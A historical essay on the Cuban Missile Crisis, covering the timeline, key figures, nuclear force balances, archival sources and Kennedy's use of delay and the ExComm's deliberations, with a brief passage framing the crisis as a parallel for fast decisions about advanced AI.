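# The Cuban Missile Crisis as a model for deciding fast under catastrophic risk

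## The thirteen days and the people who decided

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet government had secretly shipped to Cuba. By the usual count it lasted thirteen days, from 16 October, when President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw them. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that it is generally agreed to be the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Scholars and officials have since drawn lessons from it about how leaders should decide when a mistake could kill millions. For the first twenty-five years or so, they relied largely on accounts that later evidence overturned.

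### Why the missiles mattered

Cuba lies ninety miles off Florida. Its revolutionary leader, Fidel Castro, had seized American companies and allied himself with Moscow, and Kennedy had tried to get rid of him. In April 1961 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs under a CIA plan and failed. From that November the CIA ran Operation Mongoose, a programme of sabotage and assassination plots. Khrushchev expected a full American invasion to follow.

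Khrushchev also wanted to correct an imbalance in missiles. The Soviet Union had hundreds that could reach Western Europe but only a few dozen that could reach the United States, which had stationed intermediate-range Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship, Morgan (2023) ranks the defence of Cuba and the missile imbalance as Khrushchev's two strongest motives. Morgan estimates that missiles in Cuba would have doubled or tripled the number of Soviet warheads able to reach the United States.

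In May 1962 Khrushchev took the idea to the Presidium, the top decision-making body of the Soviet Communist Party, which approved it. The plan called for 36 medium-range and 24 intermediate-range missiles, and by mid-October about 43,000 Soviet personnel were in Cuba. The medium-range missiles could hit Washington, Dallas and Cincinnati. The intermediate-range missiles, which could fly more than 4,000 kilometres, were still at sea when Kennedy acted, and Khrushchev called them back.

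Kennedy and two of his closest advisers agreed early on that the missiles did not really increase the military threat, according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. They may have understated the threat somewhat, since 36 extra missiles would nearly have doubled a Soviet long-range force of about forty. But the American lead was so large that Kennedy's credibility, abroad and with voters three weeks before the midterm elections, probably weighed more with him than the change in the military balance. On 4 September he had publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive weapons in Cuba. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told his advisers on the first day. Since he had given the warning, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks.

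### The people

On the morning of 16 October Kennedy named the advisers he wanted around him. They became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, a group of about fifteen. Khrushchev consulted the Presidium, which in practice he chaired. Eleven people matter most to the story:

- John F. Kennedy, president of the United States.
- Robert Kennedy, his brother and attorney general, who met the Soviet ambassador in secret on his behalf.
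- Robert McNamara, secretary of defense and an early advocate of a blockade.
- McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser, who brought the president the news.
- Dean Rusk, secretary of state, whose department housed many of the early discussions.
- General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who pressed for an air strike.
- Llewellyn Thompson, a Soviet specialist at the State Department.
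- Nikita Khrushchev, Soviet premier, who thought of the deployment himself.
- Anastas Mikoyan, his deputy, the only man to oppose it openly when the Presidium met in May.
- Anatoly Dobrynin, Soviet ambassador in Washington, whose own government had not told him about the missiles.
- Fidel Castro, leader of Cuba, who accepted the missiles and had no say in the bargain that removed them.

### Six days in secret

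On 14 October a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed the missile sites. Analysts identified them the next day, and Bundy held the news overnight so they could prepare a proper presentation. He told Kennedy at 8:45 a.m. on 16 October. *A Chronology of Events* (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998) reconstructs what followed almost hour by hour.

The ExComm first met shortly before noon. The pictures meant little to an untrained eye, and Kennedy asked how anyone could tell that these were medium-range missiles. The analysts said they could tell by the length. They did not think the missiles were ready to fire, and they had found no nuclear warheads. That evening the CIA's deputy director estimated that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, though a single one might be ready much sooner. On 18 October an intelligence report estimated that a launch would probably take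 eighteen hours. By 20 October analysts counted sixteen operational launchers, with missiles that could be launched eight hours after an order.

Kennedy told neither the public nor Moscow what he knew. On 18 October he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who assured him that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely for defence. Kennedy replied by reading him part of his September warning. Meanwhile, his advisers argued over air strikes, an invasion, a blockade and a diplomatic approach. By 21 October he had approved a blockade, with an air strike in reserve.

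He announced it on television at 7 p.m. on Monday, 22 October. The navy would stop all offensive military equipment bound for Cuba, and the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from the island as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. He called the measure a "quarantine" because a blockade legally presupposed a state of war, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. The milder word also helped Washington win the support of the Organization of American States. As he spoke, American forces almost everywhere went to DEFCON 3, the middle level of a five-level war-readiness scale.

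### From the quarantine to the bargain

The quarantine took effect at ten in the morning on 24 October. The ExComm was in session, and its members believed that Soviet ships were about to test it. When word came that some had stopped, Rusk remarked that the two sides had been eyeball to eyeball and "the other fellow just blinked." No such stand-off took place, although the scene became the best-known moment of the crisis. *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008) establishes from American and Soviet archives that Khrushchev had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than twenty-four hours earlier.

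Neither government eased off in public. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the blockade was an act of aggression and that he would not tell his captains to respect it. Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, for the first time in its history. The navy was more careful. On 25 October it hailed the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* and let it sail on to Cuba. Work on the missile sites continued. On the morning of 26 October Kennedy told the ExComm that the quarantine alone would not get the missiles out, and that only an invasion or some kind of trade would.

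That evening a long, emotional letter arrived from Khrushchev. If the United States promised not to invade Cuba, he wrote, the need for Soviet military specialists there would disappear. On Saturday, 27 October, before the ExComm had settled on an answer, a second letter arrived with the added condition that the Americans take their Jupiter missiles out of Turkey.

On the same Saturday, several incidents occurred that neither leader had ordered. Soviet officers in Cuba, acting without Moscow's permission, shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolph Anderson. Another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East. In the Atlantic, American warship crews were harassing the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Pentagon was preparing to attack Cuba within days.

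Kennedy's formal reply offered a promise not to invade Cuba and did not mention the Jupiters. That night he sent his brother to tell Dobrynin, in confidence, that the United States would also remove the Jupiters from Turkey within a few months, provided Moscow never presented this as part of the settlement. Khrushchev and the Presidium accepted on Sunday morning, and Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba and return them to the Soviet Union. Only about half of Kennedy's senior advisers knew of the Jupiter promise, Bernstein writes, and the participants kept it from the public for about twenty-five years.

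### The dispute in November

The American count of thirteen days ends too early. Washington and Moscow continued to argue about how to verify the missiles' withdrawal and about Soviet IL-28 bombers, which could also carry nuclear bombs. Kennedy kept the quarantine until 20 November, after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the bombers, and Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until the next day. The Jupiter missiles left Turkey in April 1963.

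Moscow and Havana had yet to settle whether Soviet tactical nuclear weapons would stay in Cuba, a more dangerous question that the Americans knew nothing about. Khrushchev had sent these short-range weapons along with the long-range missiles, for use against an invading army or fleet. The bargain of 28 October did not mention them, so he at first meant to leave them in Cuba, and Norris describes a plan to train the Cubans to use them and eventually hand over the warheads. Mikoyan reached Havana on 2 November to deal with a furious Castro. Mikoyan and Khrushchev came to doubt that Castro could be trusted with the weapons, and on 22 November Mikoyan told him in a tense four-hour meeting that they were leaving too. The ship carrying them sailed on 1 December. For about a month after the crisis had supposedly ended, whether Cuba would become a nuclear power depended partly on how the two Soviet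 leaders judged Castro's temperament.

### The nuclear forces on each side

The United States was far stronger in every class of weapon that could cross the ocean. The figures below come from Norris. The American missile and bomber counts are the peaks reached in early November, after two weeks of mobilisation.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Total nuclear stockpile | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |
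| Weapons available for a strike on the other's homeland | about 3,500 | about 300 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 182 | 42 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles on alert | 112 | none |
| Strategic bombers | 1,479 | about 160 |

Other counts differ but support the same conclusion. Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, put the usable Soviet weapons at 300 to 500, and Bernstein puts a Soviet first salvo at about 250. American officials at the time estimated that the Soviet Union had about 75 intercontinental missiles, but later Soviet evidence suggests it had between 20 and 44. The two sides were much closer to equal in Europe, because the Soviet Union had more than 550 shorter-range missiles there, many probably aimed at America's allies.

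Kristensen and Norris calculate that Cuba held 158 Soviet warheads by the time of the quarantine; Morgan's figure is 164. Thirty-six were for the medium-range missiles, 24 for the intermediate-range missiles that never arrived, and nearly a hundred for tactical weapons. The Soviet general in charge of the missile troops later said that only six to eight of his missiles were operational on 28 October, fewer than the Americans had believed a week before.

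On paper, an American first strike might have destroyed most of the Soviet missiles that could hit back. But nobody could promise Kennedy that it would destroy them all, and a single one-megaton warhead from Cuba would have killed hundreds of thousands of people in an American city. For Khrushchev, the imbalance meant that a war would leave his country in ruins, whatever damage the Soviets did in return. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov recalled that the leadership knew it was outnumbered by about seventeen to one, though Norris's figures give about twelve to one.

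### How historians know what happened

Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings. Dobbs counts forty-three hours of tape, and they are the best evidence of who argued for what, since the speakers could not tidy up their words afterwards. But the microphones were in the White House, so they missed several early sessions at the State Department, and Kennedy's most private talks with his brother mostly went unrecorded. The sound is also hard to make out. In History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*, Sheldon Stern argues that even a "verbatim" transcript is partly the work of the person who makes it. Written records fill some of the gaps. For example, the CIA (1992) published notes that its director, John McCone, took on ExComm meetings. Another limitation is that the tapes preserve what people in the room believed, and those people were often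 misinformed about events elsewhere.

Memoirs came first and did the most to shape the popular story, especially Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969). He drafted it with a presidential campaign in mind, and after his assassination in 1968, Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, edited it heavily. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Sorensen admitted that he had cut an explicit reference to the Jupiter deal. Early accounts from the Kennedy circle also portrayed Robert Kennedy as a dove from the start, but on the tapes of the first day he is among the leading advocates of invading Cuba and wonders aloud about staging an incident as a pretext. Stern concludes that nobody should still treat the book as a reliable account of the ExComm meetings. It remains useful as evidence of what Robert Kennedy wanted readers to believe and as the only record of a few private conversations,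 though those accounts often can't be checked.

There are no tapes from the Soviet side. The nearest equivalent is a set of shorthand notes that Vladimir Malin, an aide to Khrushchev, took at Presidium meetings. Because he wrote them during the meetings, they are more valuable than recollections, but they are terse, and readers often have to guess at the reasoning between lines. In 2008, Dobbs found that most official Soviet and Cuban records were still closed to Western historians, and he estimated that the public could see less than half of the American ones. The Joint Chiefs ordered the recordings of their own meetings destroyed in 1974, and only 31 pages of notes from the crisis survive.

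The last kind of evidence comes from conferences held between 1987 and 2002 in Florida, Moscow and Havana, where scholars brought surviving participants together and showed them newly released documents. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, had begun a campaign in 1987 to obtain such documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Gribkov mentioned in passing at the 1992 Havana conference that Soviet forces had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba during the crisis. McNamara, who was secretary of defense in 1962, had not heard this before.

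Such testimony can reveal what no American file contained, but it comes from old men with reputations to protect, so the details need checking. Relying on Soviet sources, Chang and Kornbluh reported as late as 1998 that twenty of a planned forty nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, whereas Norris counts 36 for the medium-range missiles alone. Soviet participants also said that the commander in Cuba had at one stage been free to fire the tactical weapons on his own authority, and historians still disagree about whether Khrushchev ever gave him that authority. Where the tapes and a memoir conflict over what someone said in the ExComm, the tapes should take precedence. Claims about Soviet intentions deserve more caution because much less of the evidence is open to inspection.

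### Why the crisis comes up in discussions of AI

People concerned about artificial intelligence look to October 1962 because they fear that leaders may again have to decide quickly about something they poorly understand. Part of the fear concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to align systems much more capable than people, and one proposal, automated alignment, is to have AI systems do much of the research on aligning their more capable successors. The time pressure comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further. If that process ran fast, a president or the head of a company might have only days or weeks to decide whether to trust a new system, stop work on it or confront a rival who would not stop, and might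 be unable to undo a wrong choice. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced pressures similar in some respects, and Dobbs considers their crisis the best-documented case of an American president deciding at a time of supreme national danger.

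## How Kennedy gained time before acting

Kennedy learned of the missiles late, but he had some control over how soon he acted. Gaining time means delaying an irreversible decision so that leaders can gather evidence, work out options and see how the opponent replies. In *Ask the Experts* (2022), a set of comments from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), former American homeland security official Juliette Kayyem writes that Kennedy kept putting off the point of no return. She thinks the response to the crisis succeeded largely for this reason.

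Kennedy decided within hours that the missiles had to go and postponed only the choice of means, though the delay can look like indecision from the outside. Meanwhile, he ordered more photographs and had the military prepare a strike. An undecided president would have reached the weekend with the same choices he had on Tuesday and less time to make them. Waiting a week would have been no achievement if the missiles had needed another six months of work, because Kennedy would already have had plenty of time.

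### The clock the Americans thought they faced

At the first meeting on 16 October, McNamara proposed that the United States bomb Cuba only if it could do so before the missiles became operational. He argued that once they could fire, nobody could promise to destroy them all before a crew launched one, and a launch would almost certainly cause chaos somewhere within 600 to 1,000 miles of Cuba. The transcript in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* shows that Rusk disagreed at once. He said that firing the missiles would start a general nuclear war, so the Soviets had more to decide than whether to use a missile before they lost it. McNamara answered that Washington did not know how Moscow communicated with the sites or who controlled the warheads. He said he would strongly advise against an air attack if he knew that a launcher had a warhead and could fire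 it.

How long Kennedy could wait depended on when the missiles would be ready, and the analysts kept changing their estimate. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* reports that on the first morning they found it hard to tell whether any missile could be fired, because the photographs did not show whether the sites had the hard, stable platforms needed for a launch. That evening the estimate was two weeks, according to the transcript of the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*. From 18 October, a joint group of missile, nuclear and photographic specialists issued written evaluations, with almost daily supplements.

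| Date of estimate | When the analysts thought the missiles could fire | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October, evening | All known medium-range missiles within two weeks, one perhaps much sooner | JFK Library transcript |
| 18 October | Sixteen missiles on eight launchers operational now, able to launch within 18 hours of an order | State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* |
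| 19 October | A second medium-range regiment within a week; longer-range sites between six weeks' time and late December | State Department, second evaluation |
| 20 October | Some missiles at four sites within about 8 hours in an emergency; full readiness at one site now, at the other three by dates up to 1 November | State Department's *Supplement 1 to Joint Evaluation* |
| 27 October | Five of six medium-range sites fully operational, the sixth the next day | State Department's *Supplement 7 to Joint Evaluation* |
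| 28 October | All 24 medium-range launchers fully operational | State Department's *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* |

The analysts moved individual dates both earlier and later. For one site near Sagua La Grande, east of Havana, they changed the date from 1 November to 22 October, and then to 25 October in a further supplement that the State Department has published.

Part of the trouble was that "operational" could mean two things. The State Department's *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* distinguished them on 21 October. A site had an emergency capability if it could launch some missiles when ordered to. It had a full capability if it could fire its whole first load within about six to eight hours and a second load four to six hours later. McNamara's deadline had passed by the evening of 18 October if emergency capability counted, before Kennedy had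 chosen anything, but if only full capability counted, it passed site by site over the following ten days. The analysts also concluded that the Soviet crews were systematically bringing whole regiments to full readiness rather than rushing to get single missiles ready. They never found a warhead, and on 28 October they still had no direct knowledge of any in Cuba, but they thought it prudent to assume that the missiles had them.

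The danger Kennedy faced grew in steps, and there was no single date after which a strike became pointless. Those who wanted to bomb accepted with little difficulty that some missiles might already be able to fire. On 20 October Rusk asked Taylor whether the United States dared to attack such missiles, and Taylor replied that leaving them in place was riskier. McNamara, who had argued that any strike must come before the missiles could fire, by then wanted a blockade.

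### Six days of secrecy

At the first meeting, Kennedy said he wanted secrecy because warning the allies meant warning everybody. If he announced an attack four days ahead, the Soviets could announce within three days that they had put warheads on the missiles and would fire them if he attacked. Taylor added that evening that the missiles were mobile and could be hidden under trees almost at once.

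Officials tried hard to prevent leaks. They stopped sending copies of the U-2 film to the usual military commands, and Bundy suggested describing the White House meetings as "intensive budget review sessions." McNamara still expected members of Congress to find out within about a week, and he was roughly right. By 20 October Bundy reported intense pressure from the press, and Kennedy addressed the nation two days later.

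Waiting six days put the United States at surprisingly little military disadvantage. McNamara said on the first morning that aircraft could strike within hours if absolutely essential, but that the Chiefs would prefer to take days. That evening he named Saturday, 20 October, as the earliest date for a properly planned attack on the missiles. Kennedy would not have to decide on the attack until Friday, and before then he only had to decide to get the forces ready. Even Taylor, who wanted one hard blow, asked for two or three more days of photography and saw "no hurry." By Saturday the Chiefs were recommending an attack on Tuesday, 23 October, when their forces would be ready. Kennedy gave his speech on Monday, the day before their proposed attack.

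During those days the Americans learned that their list of targets had been badly incomplete. On 16 October they knew of three sites. On the 17th, U-2s photographed two more medium-range sites at Sagua La Grande. A regiment seemed to be moving in that day, as 35 vehicles arrived in the 105 minutes between two U-2 passes. An air strike on the afternoon of the 16th would have missed that regiment.

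The delay also left time to consider McNamara's main worry, that nobody had properly thought through what would happen after an attack. At the evening meeting he asked, "How, how do we stop at that point?" and proposed that the State and Defense Departments write down the alternatives and their likely consequences that night. By Saturday Kennedy had one written plan for a blockade and another for an air strike.

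### What a three-hour decision might have been

Richard Neustadt, a Harvard scholar of the presidency, remembered Robert Kennedy saying after the crisis that a decision made in three hours would have had much more serious repercussions. Neustadt told The Harvard Crimson this when the transcripts of the first day became public, and he thought they added force to the remark.

This account is secondhand, and Robert Kennedy had an interest in protecting his version of events, but the tape of the first meeting supports half of it. Near the end, the president ran through the possible attacks, starting with a strike on the missile sites alone. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said. He left open a wider air campaign and an invasion. Vice President Lyndon Johnson also preferred to take the missiles out, and Bundy had to ask whether they had definitely ruled out a political approach. Foreign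 Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) also describes an initial consensus for air strikes. In *Inside JFK's Decisionmaking During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Sherwin, 2020), the historian Martin Sherwin goes further and writes that Kennedy agreed that morning to bomb the missiles and invade Cuba, but this overstates what Kennedy said about an invasion.

Nobody at the first meeting proposed a blockade instead of bombing. Taylor wanted a blockade alongside an air strike, and Rusk wanted to isolate Cuba without yet blockading it by force. That evening, nearly seven hours after the discussion began, McNamara first described a blockade as a separate option, and he said it had major defects. If Kennedy had been forced to choose by mid-afternoon, he would very probably have chosen to bomb.

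The tape can't show whether bombing would have turned out much worse, which is the other half of the remark. Sherwin is certain that the Chiefs' plan would have led to nuclear war. Dobbs thinks Khrushchev might have accepted the humiliation, retaliated in Berlin, or lost control of officers in Cuba who had tactical nuclear weapons. Dobbs's range of outcomes seems closer to what anyone can know. The comparison also leaves out the time between a decision and an attack. If Kennedy had decided in three hours but the air force had taken until Saturday to prepare, he would still have had four days to change his mind, although changing course is harder after a decision than before one.

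### The quarantine as a reversible step

The generals objected most to the delay that began with the quarantine. The quarantine was a reversible step, one that applies pressure but that a leader can stop or undo before it causes the harm everyone fears. The navy could stop a ship and then let it go. McNamara expected the Chiefs' planned air strike of 800 sorties to kill several thousand Russians, after which the United States might lose control of events. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, described the choice as one between limited and unlimited force, and was willing to consider unlimited force later, but not as the first step. They made these arguments on Saturday, 20 October, according to the *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*, which the website JFK: The Last Speech reproduces.

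A blockade would stop more missiles from reaching Cuba by sea. It might stop warheads too, if none had yet arrived, although Taylor doubted that it would work against aircraft. It would leave in place the bombers, the missiles already on the island and the crews working on them. Kennedy himself pointed out that, by the intelligence estimate, about fifty missiles would be operational by mid-December if he blockaded Cuba and did nothing about the sites.

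Kennedy accepted this partly because the blockade left him other options. He could tighten it by adding petroleum to the list of banned cargoes. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wanted to do this at once, but Kennedy preferred to wait, possibly for a week. He could negotiate, and he and McNamara both expected that they would then have to give up the missiles in Turkey and Italy. He could also still bomb the missile sites, and he told the military to have a strike ready within three days and to take the preparatory steps for an invasion. To keep a first clash from spreading, he suggested telling the Turks and Italians not to fire their missiles even if the Soviets attacked them.

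The quarantine was also meant to show whether the Soviets would stop work on the missiles. Robert Kennedy proposed to blockade first, wait a short time for the Soviets to react, and bomb if they kept building. The president reasoned that after a blockade on Sunday he would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work had stopped. The quarantine began later than that, and work did not stop. Photographs up to 23 October showed no change in the pace of construction, according to the CIA's *Supplement 5 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*. Photographs from the 25th showed rapid work at four medium-range sites. Under his brother's plan, the United States would have bombed at that point, but Kennedy waited for a reply from Khrushchev instead. If no reply had come, the same choice might now look like indecision.

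By choosing a quarantine, Kennedy gave up the chance of a surprise attack. Taylor told the council that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would then camouflage them too well for the Americans to find. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, had made the same complaint to Kennedy the day before, and Sherwin quotes him predicting that a blockade would lead "right into war." Taylor was partly right. By 28 October the analysts reported that camouflage was spreading and becoming more effective, that the Soviets were dispersing their forces, and that new anti-aircraft guns protected many of the sites. But the analysts could still account for all 24 launchers that day using photographs.

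John McCone, the CIA director, raised a different danger: during a long wait, the Cubans could launch the missiles whenever they liked. His agency's specialists had already helped to address this concern. They judged that Soviet crews manned the missiles and that Moscow would command any launch, though they had not found the communications link.

### The ships that had already turned

On the morning of Wednesday, 24 October, the Soviet ships closest to the quarantine line, the *Kimovsk* and the *Yuri Gagarin*, were more than 500 nautical miles away and heading home. Dobbs (2008) plotted their positions from American and Soviet records in *One Minute To Midnight*. In the popular story, however, Kennedy's nerve was tested at the line. Robert Kennedy's memoir places two Soviet ships within a few miles of it soon after ten that morning, with the navy expecting to board one before eleven.

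Early on October 23, Khrushchev ordered sixteen missile-carrying ships to turn around. A senior American naval officer later recorded the time of the turn as 3 a.m. in Washington, eight hours after Kennedy began his speech and thirty-one hours before the quarantine took effect. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had inconclusive reports during Tuesday night that ships were turning, but didn't tell the navy's command post until 10:40 on Wednesday morning. When Kennedy heard, he ordered the aircraft carrier *Essex* not to engage the ships and to give them time to turn around.

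The order to the *Essex* changed nothing, since no ship was close enough to intercept, but it does show that Kennedy would have let one go. The day and a half between his speech and the start of the quarantine was a more useful delay, because it let Khrushchev turn his ships around before they met an American destroyer. Khrushchev also used that time to tell five ships already close to Cuba to keep going, and one of them, the *Aleksandrovsk*, reached port at dawn on the 23rd with nuclear warheads aboard.

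On Thursday the navy could have stopped the tanker *Bucharest*. By then tankers were apparently the only Soviet ships still heading for Cuba, according to an intelligence note in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*. When the Americans asked about its cargo, the *Bucharest* reported that it was carrying petroleum products. Kennedy had left petroleum off the list of banned goods, so the navy could let the tanker through without making an exception.

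### The reprisal Kennedy put off

Kennedy's hardest wait came on Saturday, 27 October, after the Soviets shot down Major Anderson's U-2. The ExComm had agreed earlier that week that if this happened, American aircraft would destroy the anti-aircraft site responsible. Kennedy withheld the order and chose to send reconnaissance planes again on Sunday. If they came under fire and Moscow had sent no satisfactory answer, he would then decide about the anti-aircraft sites.

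The evidence alone was a reason to wait. A day later the analysts still listed two possible causes for the loss of the plane: an anti-aircraft missile from the nearby site at Banes, which they thought more likely, and hypoxia, in which the pilot passes out from lack of oxygen. A raid on a single anti-aircraft site would also have been a bigger step than it sounds, because on 16 October the planners had counted those sites as part of the general air campaign, which Kennedy thought much more dangerous than a strike on the ballistic missiles. And a reprisal would have punished Khrushchev for something his officers had done without his permission.

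The delay gave President Kennedy one more night. In that time Robert Kennedy took the offer about the Jupiters to Dobrynin, and by Sunday morning Washington time Khrushchev had accepted. It is impossible to say whether an air raid on Saturday evening would have stopped him, but he would have had to accept just after the raid had killed Soviet soldiers. President Kennedy had only postponed the reprisal, and if another plane had been lost on Sunday with no word from Moscow, he would have found it much harder to refuse.

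### What the waiting cost

Kennedy knew that waiting increased the danger. On 20 October he agreed with Taylor that the missile threat was growing each day, and added that they might look back and wish they had acted earlier. Between 18 and 28 October the number of launchers that analysts called operational rose from eight to 24. On the 27th they estimated that the Soviets could fire up to 24 missiles within six to eight hours of an order, and up to 24 more a few hours later. The real increase may have been smaller, since the Soviet missile commander later said that only six to eight missiles were operational at the end. But Kennedy had to rely on the analysts' estimate, which implied that each day's delay would make a failed air strike more deadly.

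Secrecy also carried risks, as Rusk warned on the first morning. The United States had 42 allies, and a sudden attack could expose all of them to Soviet retaliation without consultation or warning. He feared that NATO would crumble, as it briefly had in 1956 when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, and that several Latin American governments might fall. Bundy was less troubled, and expected the Europeans to reply that they lived with Soviet missiles and the Americans could too. Johnson admitted that leaving out Congress and the allies was "a breach of faith" but wanted to do it anyway, because he did not think they would help much. By the time most of them heard, Kennedy had chosen the quarantine, and they could only decide whether to support it. Secrecy also limited the advice he got from inside the government. On the first day he wanted only two of the State Department's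 Soviet specialists, Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, to know.

The military preparations that made it safe for Kennedy to wait also made it harder to keep waiting. He could try a blockade first because he had an air strike in reserve, but keeping that option ready required assembling aircraft, ships and troops, and flying low over the sites every day to update the target lists. Those flights drew fire, and by the afternoon of 27 October the Joint Chiefs were recommending a full air attack no later than Monday, followed by an invasion.

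Kennedy refused to set the deadline himself. At the meeting on October 20, McCone wanted to give the Soviets seventy-two hours to dismantle the missiles before American aircraft destroyed them, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, also mentioned seventy-two hours. McNamara thought an ultimatum was too risky. A seventy-two-hour deadline starting with the quarantine would have expired at 10 a.m. on Saturday, almost a day before Khrushchev's acceptance reached Washington.

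## How the ExComm produced options and who made the choice

The days Kennedy gained were useful because his advisers did more than repeat the first morning's arguments. An advisory group can propose options, compare their likely consequences, or make the decision, and it may be good at one of these but poor at another. The ExComm came up with most of the options and debated them at length, but Kennedy made the decisions himself. He made one of the most important with a handful of people, while much of the ExComm knew nothing about it.

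### The first evening

At lunchtime on 16 October, Kennedy still saw few options besides bombing. He showed the photographs to Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, and said he supposed the alternatives were to "go in by air and wipe them out" or to find some other way of making the weapons useless. Stevenson asked him to explore a peaceful solution first. The list of options grew at that evening's ExComm meeting. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, by Naftali and Zelikow, describes the lunchtime exchange in its introduction to the meeting's transcript.

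McNamara and Gilpatric spent the forty minutes before the meeting outlining three courses of action. The political course was to approach Castro, Khrushchev and the allies openly. McNamara expected it to fail, and thought it would almost rule out force afterwards because the missiles might be ready by then. The military course ranged from an air attack on the missiles, which he thought would take several hundred sorties, to an invasion by 90,000 to more than 150,000 men. The third course, between these two, was to blockade future shipments of offensive weapons, keep Cuba under open surveillance, and declare that the United States would attack at once if Cuba made any offensive move. Bundy had to ask whom it would attack, and McNamara said the Soviet Union.

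This blockade differed a good deal from the quarantine of the following week. As McNamara first described it, the blockade included no demand to remove the missiles and amounted to living with them while threatening retaliation.

The discussion returned to the three sizes of air attack that Kennedy had listed that morning. Bundy preferred the smallest, a strike on the missiles alone, because it matched the September warning. Taylor reported that the Chiefs would rather take no military action than hit only the missiles, since aircraft based in Cuba could then strike back at the United States. "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one, General," Kennedy replied. He worried that after a wider attack he would have no argument left against invading. Robert Kennedy pointed out that the Soviets could rebuild the sites within months, and wondered whether the United States should get the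 fighting over with and take its losses.

The bombing options probably dominated partly because officers had already worked on them. They came with sortie counts, target lists and an earliest date, while the blockade proposal was only a few sentences long.

Two other possibilities came up that evening, but the group pursued neither. Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, suggested having an intermediary tell Castro that the Soviets were using him and might bargain him away, and give him twenty-four hours to respond. Rusk put the chance that Castro would break with Moscow at perhaps one in a hundred, and Kennedy saw little value in the idea. Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. Any case for doing nothing depended on the answer. McNamara said that the Chiefs thought "substantially" and that he thought not at all, but nobody then proposed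 leaving the missiles alone.

### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

By the evening of Thursday, 18 October, most of the advisers favoured a blockade. *President Kennedy's Decision to Impose a Blockade in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Cohn, 1992) cites a count of eleven for it and six for an air strike. The next morning Kennedy spent forty-five minutes with the Joint Chiefs, who had just agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning. The transcript of the meeting is in *The Presidential Recordings, John F. Kennedy* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001).

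Kennedy did not think he had any satisfactory alternatives. He talked less about Cuba than about West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside communist East Germany. The Soviets wanted the Western powers to leave the city. If he attacked Cuba, he said, the Soviets might take West Berlin by force, and he would have no answer except nuclear weapons. If he blockaded Cuba, they might blockade Berlin and say that he had started it. If he did nothing, they would press him over Berlin anyway once all the missiles in Cuba were ready.

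LeMay expected no reprisal, provided Kennedy made clear that the United States would fight for Berlin. He said the Soviets had backed off before when Americans took a strong stand, citing the landing of US Marines in Lebanon in 1958. He called a blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich," where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. Taylor thought the Soviets would do something to save face, though less than Kennedy feared. Kennedy was not persuaded. He argued that the Soviets could not let the Americans destroy their missiles and kill a lot of Russians without responding, any more than he could ignore the missiles.

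Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, objected on more practical grounds. A complete blockade would need fewer forces than a partial one, which would require the navy to stop and search neutral ships. But a complete blockade would confront the Soviet Union immediately, because Soviet bloc ships were carrying the weapons. General Earle Wheeler, the head of the army, thought a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion together carried the lowest risk for the American population. He said the United States could be absolutely sure about the missiles only by occupying the island.

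The Chiefs gave Kennedy no new option, but he had to defend his doubts about an air strike to the people most likely to find fault with them. Neither side changed its mind. As he left on a campaign trip afterwards, he asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open until he returned, but also asked Robert Kennedy and Sorensen to "pull the group together."

### Two drafting groups

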